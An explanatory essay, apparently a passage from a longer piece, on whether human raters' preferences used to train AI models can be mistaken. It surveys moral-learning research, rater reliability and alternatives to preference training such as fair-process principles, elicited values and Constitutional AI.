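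Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, adds evidence that such learning can go beyond habit. When a rat rests after exploring a maze, its brain activity includes sequences for shortcuts it has never taken. Infants seem to form expectations about how people treat each other, not only about how people treat the infants themselves. Railton concludes that people can become sensitive to harm and benefit through general learning, without an inborn set of moral rules. If he is right, Maya's liking for one reply may reflect a lot of experience of what helps bereaved people, even if she can't explain why she likes it.

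The psychologist Joshua Greene accepts much of this evidence but thinks it supports a weaker conclusion. In *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (Greene, 2017), he argues that good intuitions require representative experience and feedback that matches what we value. Someone who learns to fish in the Caribbean may manage in the Mediterranean but not on the ice in Manitoba. She also needs a teacher who knows which fish are worth catching, which depends on whether she wants to eat them, sell them or enjoy the struggle of landing them.

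Maya's experience of comforting people may fall short on both counts. When she reassures a friend, she sees the friend's relief immediately, but she is much less likely to find out months later that the friend learned it was baseless. Her liking for reply A could therefore be a good guide to what brings quick relief but a bad one to what a stranger should hear from an AI system about a medical question.

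Railton could answer that people don't learn only from approval. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), he notes that children of three or four will question an adult's rule if they think it is unfair or causes undue harm. This is good evidence that they can learn more than their teachers intend. But people can only object to a harm they are aware of, and a rater who never sees what happens to the daughter is poorly placed to notice one.

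Greene also distinguishes how people acquire an intuition from how they use it. A person may develop an aversion to violence from many varied experiences, but still be unable to switch it off in an unusual case where violence would save lives. Greene thinks such intuitions can be "the right answers to the wrong questions". *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* similarly argues that philosophers shouldn't rely on an intuition just because a sophisticated learning process produced it, and must give some reason to trust it in the case at hand.

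How people feel about something also depends on more than how good it is. *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning* reports experiments in which people's feelings about a reward depended on its size, what they had expected, and what they might have got instead. A rater who has just read five cold replies may therefore like a mildly kind one more than she would have after five warm ones.

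### Reliable judgments from unreliable feelings

Even if Maya's likings are right only 60 per cent of the time, her ratings may be right more often. Hutton (2025), in *Unreliable emotions and ethical knowledge*, argues that people can gain ethical knowledge from unreliable emotions if they learn to spot the ones that don't fit. He says emotions can go wrong because people absorb prejudices from their society, or because of irrelevant things such as hangovers and irritating noises. (He treats the experiments on these irrelevant influences as provisional, because many findings in social psychology have failed to replicate.) Someone who notices that she is in a foul mood can decline to conclude that a remark was an insult.

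Withholding ratings when there are signs of trouble could make the remaining ratings more reliable. Maya's likings are right for 60 pairs out of 100. Suppose she sees signs of trouble in 20 of the 40 cases where she is wrong and 10 of the 60 where she is right, and withholds her rating each time. That leaves 50 correct ratings and 20 mistaken ones, so about 71 per cent of the ratings she gives are right. A seven-to-three vote among such raters would multiply the odds in favour of the majority's choice by 39 instead of 5.

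This works only if the rating form lets her abstain, and it works better against moods than against prejudices. A rater knows when she has a headache, but if everyone around her shares her prejudice, she may have no sign of it. The remaining errors would then be the shared ones, which are the hardest to outvote.

### Reflection, expertise and giving reasons

Asking raters to think harder seems to change some judgments. Greene cites experiments with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Researchers used it both to measure how readily people question their first thoughts and to encourage them to do so. In both cases, people's moral judgments varied with how much they relied on intuition. But the effect may not be robust. *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)* notes that some studies link deliberation with a preference for saving more lives and others don't.

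A change isn't always an improvement, either. In 1991 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams and compared their ratings with those of expert tasters. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.11 for students who wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. A likely explanation is that these students gave too much weight to whatever was easy to put into words.

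The jam experiment counts against making raters explain every choice. But it used experts' views as the standard, and people can have a taste without putting it into words. Factual claims are different because designers can check them. Designers might do best to ask raters for reasons about factual claims and let them judge warmth without a written analysis. No experiment described here tests that combination.

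People who can't give a reason may still be right. In one study, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people about an adult brother and sister who secretly have sex once, with contraception, and come to no harm. Many condemned the pair but struggled to say why, which Haidt called moral dumbfounding. Railton replies that the pair took a reckless risk with their relationship, so the condemnation may have been sensible even if people couldn't defend it. His reply is plausible for this story, but someone could find a hidden risk behind almost any prejudice. Designers would therefore need independent evidence that raters were responding to the risk.

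Expertise helps most where experts have had good feedback. Chess players find out whether their moves worked, and emergency doctors find out which patients survive. An emergency doctor therefore has a good basis for judging A's claim about the heart attack, but she may have learned no more than Maya about how a daughter feels a year later. Without expertise, raters may rely on poor substitutes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo reported in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) that an assertive tone distorted how many factual errors people perceived in a model's output. This is worrying in the daughter's case because the unsupported claim in reply A is also the more confident one.

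### Alternatives to training on preferences

Researchers who think preferences deserve less weight, or a different kind of weight, have proposed several alternatives. These alternatives differ in the input they take from people and in their assumptions about correctness.

| Approach | What people provide | What can be correct or mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Better models of preferences | Choices and comparisons | A choice, compared with what the person would prefer after more thought |
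| Standards for a role | Judgments of how well a reply meets a standard | The judgments |
| Fair treatment of claims | Claims, and a part in choosing principles | Nothing about preferences, though a process can be fair or unfair |
| Elicited values | Values, and views on which are wiser | The view that one value is wiser than another in a situation |
| Written principles | The principles | Whether a reply complies |

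Those who want to keep preferences as the main data can model people's mistakes in more detail. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends models of "resource rationality", which explain many apparent errors as the result of using limited time and attention sensibly. A system using such a model would give more weight to choices people had thought about for longer. The model could help with the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified, because it limits which patterns of error the system considers. But it does so by assuming a norm, as they said any solution must. The jam experiment also suggests that more thought doesn't always deserve more weight.

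A harder problem for this approach is that people's values change. If someone takes up the violin and comes to care about music, her later preferences aren't simply better-informed versions of her earlier ones. A system that tries to satisfy what she would prefer after reflection has to decide whether that reflection starts from her earlier values or her later ones.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose a different target in the same paper. In their view, an AI system should meet the standards of its role, such as those of a good assistant, and the people concerned should agree on those standards. A good assistant would admit uncertainty about what someone wants, leave hard choices to that person, respect her deeper values as well as her immediate requests, and consider other people's interests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that much of RLHF already works this way in practice, because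 designers ask raters how helpful or truthful a reply is rather than what they want for themselves.

This approach fits Geach's idea that things are good *as* something. It gives the seven votes a clear meaning, as judgments that A is the better answer from an assistant, and those judgments can be wrong. But people can agree on the role and still disagree about what it requires. Both sides in the daughter's case could accept that a good assistant is kind and honest. People could also agree on a bad standard, so agreement alone can't show that a standard is correct.

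That last problem is less pressing for Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that designers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than for the correct moral principles. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) develop this idea and object that goals such as following human intentions, or being helpful, honest and harmless, give too little guidance when a system affects several people. They also think such goals have the wrong kind of justification, because nobody has justified them to the people affected. On their account, an AI system should follow principles that come out of a fair process.

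This is the only one of the five approaches that rests mainly on people's claim to be heard. It would still work if Hume were right and no preference could be mistaken. Its weakness is that a fair process can produce a poor principle, for instance if most people voted for reassurance above all else. Gabriel could reply that people wouldn't endorse such a principle on reflection, but he would then be relying on reflection to correct mistakes, and the evidence that it does is mixed.

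It is also unclear how to treat claims of unequal strength. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* applies John Broome's theory that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and argues for some randomness in automated decisions. This seems reasonable for two replies that are on a par, since a system could send each some of the time. But it seems wrong for A and B, because a system that sent A to seven in ten bereaved people would be misleading them in order to be fair to raters, who have little claim in the matter.

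Another approach is to ask people directly about their values. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman used a chatbot to interview 500 Americans about what should guide an AI model's reply in a difficult situation, such as a question about abortion. Participants then compared values that others had proposed and said which was wiser in that situation. This method makes the strongest assumption about correctness, because it asks people to judge the values themselves. About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented, which is encouraging if the aim is to respect their claims, but it isn't evidence that the values they chose were wiser.

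Finally, developers can write principles and have a model apply them, a method called Constitutional AI. The model compares replies against these principles, and its judgments help train the system. *Constitutional AI Alignment* quotes an early instruction to choose the response that is "as harmless and ethical as possible". The method needs far fewer human ratings, and anyone can read the principles and object to them.

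But someone or something still has to decide what the principles require. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites findings that in a substantial share of preference data, the principles either conflict or don't favour either reply. In the daughter's case, a principle of kindness might favour A and a principle of honesty B. The developers could add a rule that honesty comes first, but they would then have to say how much unkindness honesty can justify. Railton traces the general problem to Hume, who saw that if every rule needed another rule to apply it, nobody could ever begin to apply one.

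In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares the model's task with a judge's. When earlier cases support more than one ruling, a judge decides by considering justice, policy and the like, and gives reasons that later judges can use. Developers could similarly give a model decided cases as well as principles. A panel might rule that B was the better reply to the daughter and explain why, and the model could reason from that ruling to the case of the dead pet. The panel's preferences would then carry a great deal of weight, so it would matter even more whether they were correct.

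### How developers use raters in 2026

Developers haven't chosen a single approach. Ghafouri and colleagues (2026) describe RLHF as the dominant method of aligning language models with human values. They report that developers usually train reward models to predict the majority's choice and remove or discount pairs on which raters disagree a lot. This avoids training on guesses, but it also discards cases in which a minority of raters may have noticed something the majority missed.

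Anthropic relies partly on written principles. When it published a new constitution in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible replies. The model does some of the work that human raters do elsewhere, and it can compare far more replies than they can without getting tired. But Condorcet's conditions still apply. Ten thousand rankings from one model aren't ten thousand independent votes, and if the model has learned to rank reassuring replies too high, all of them will share that mistake.
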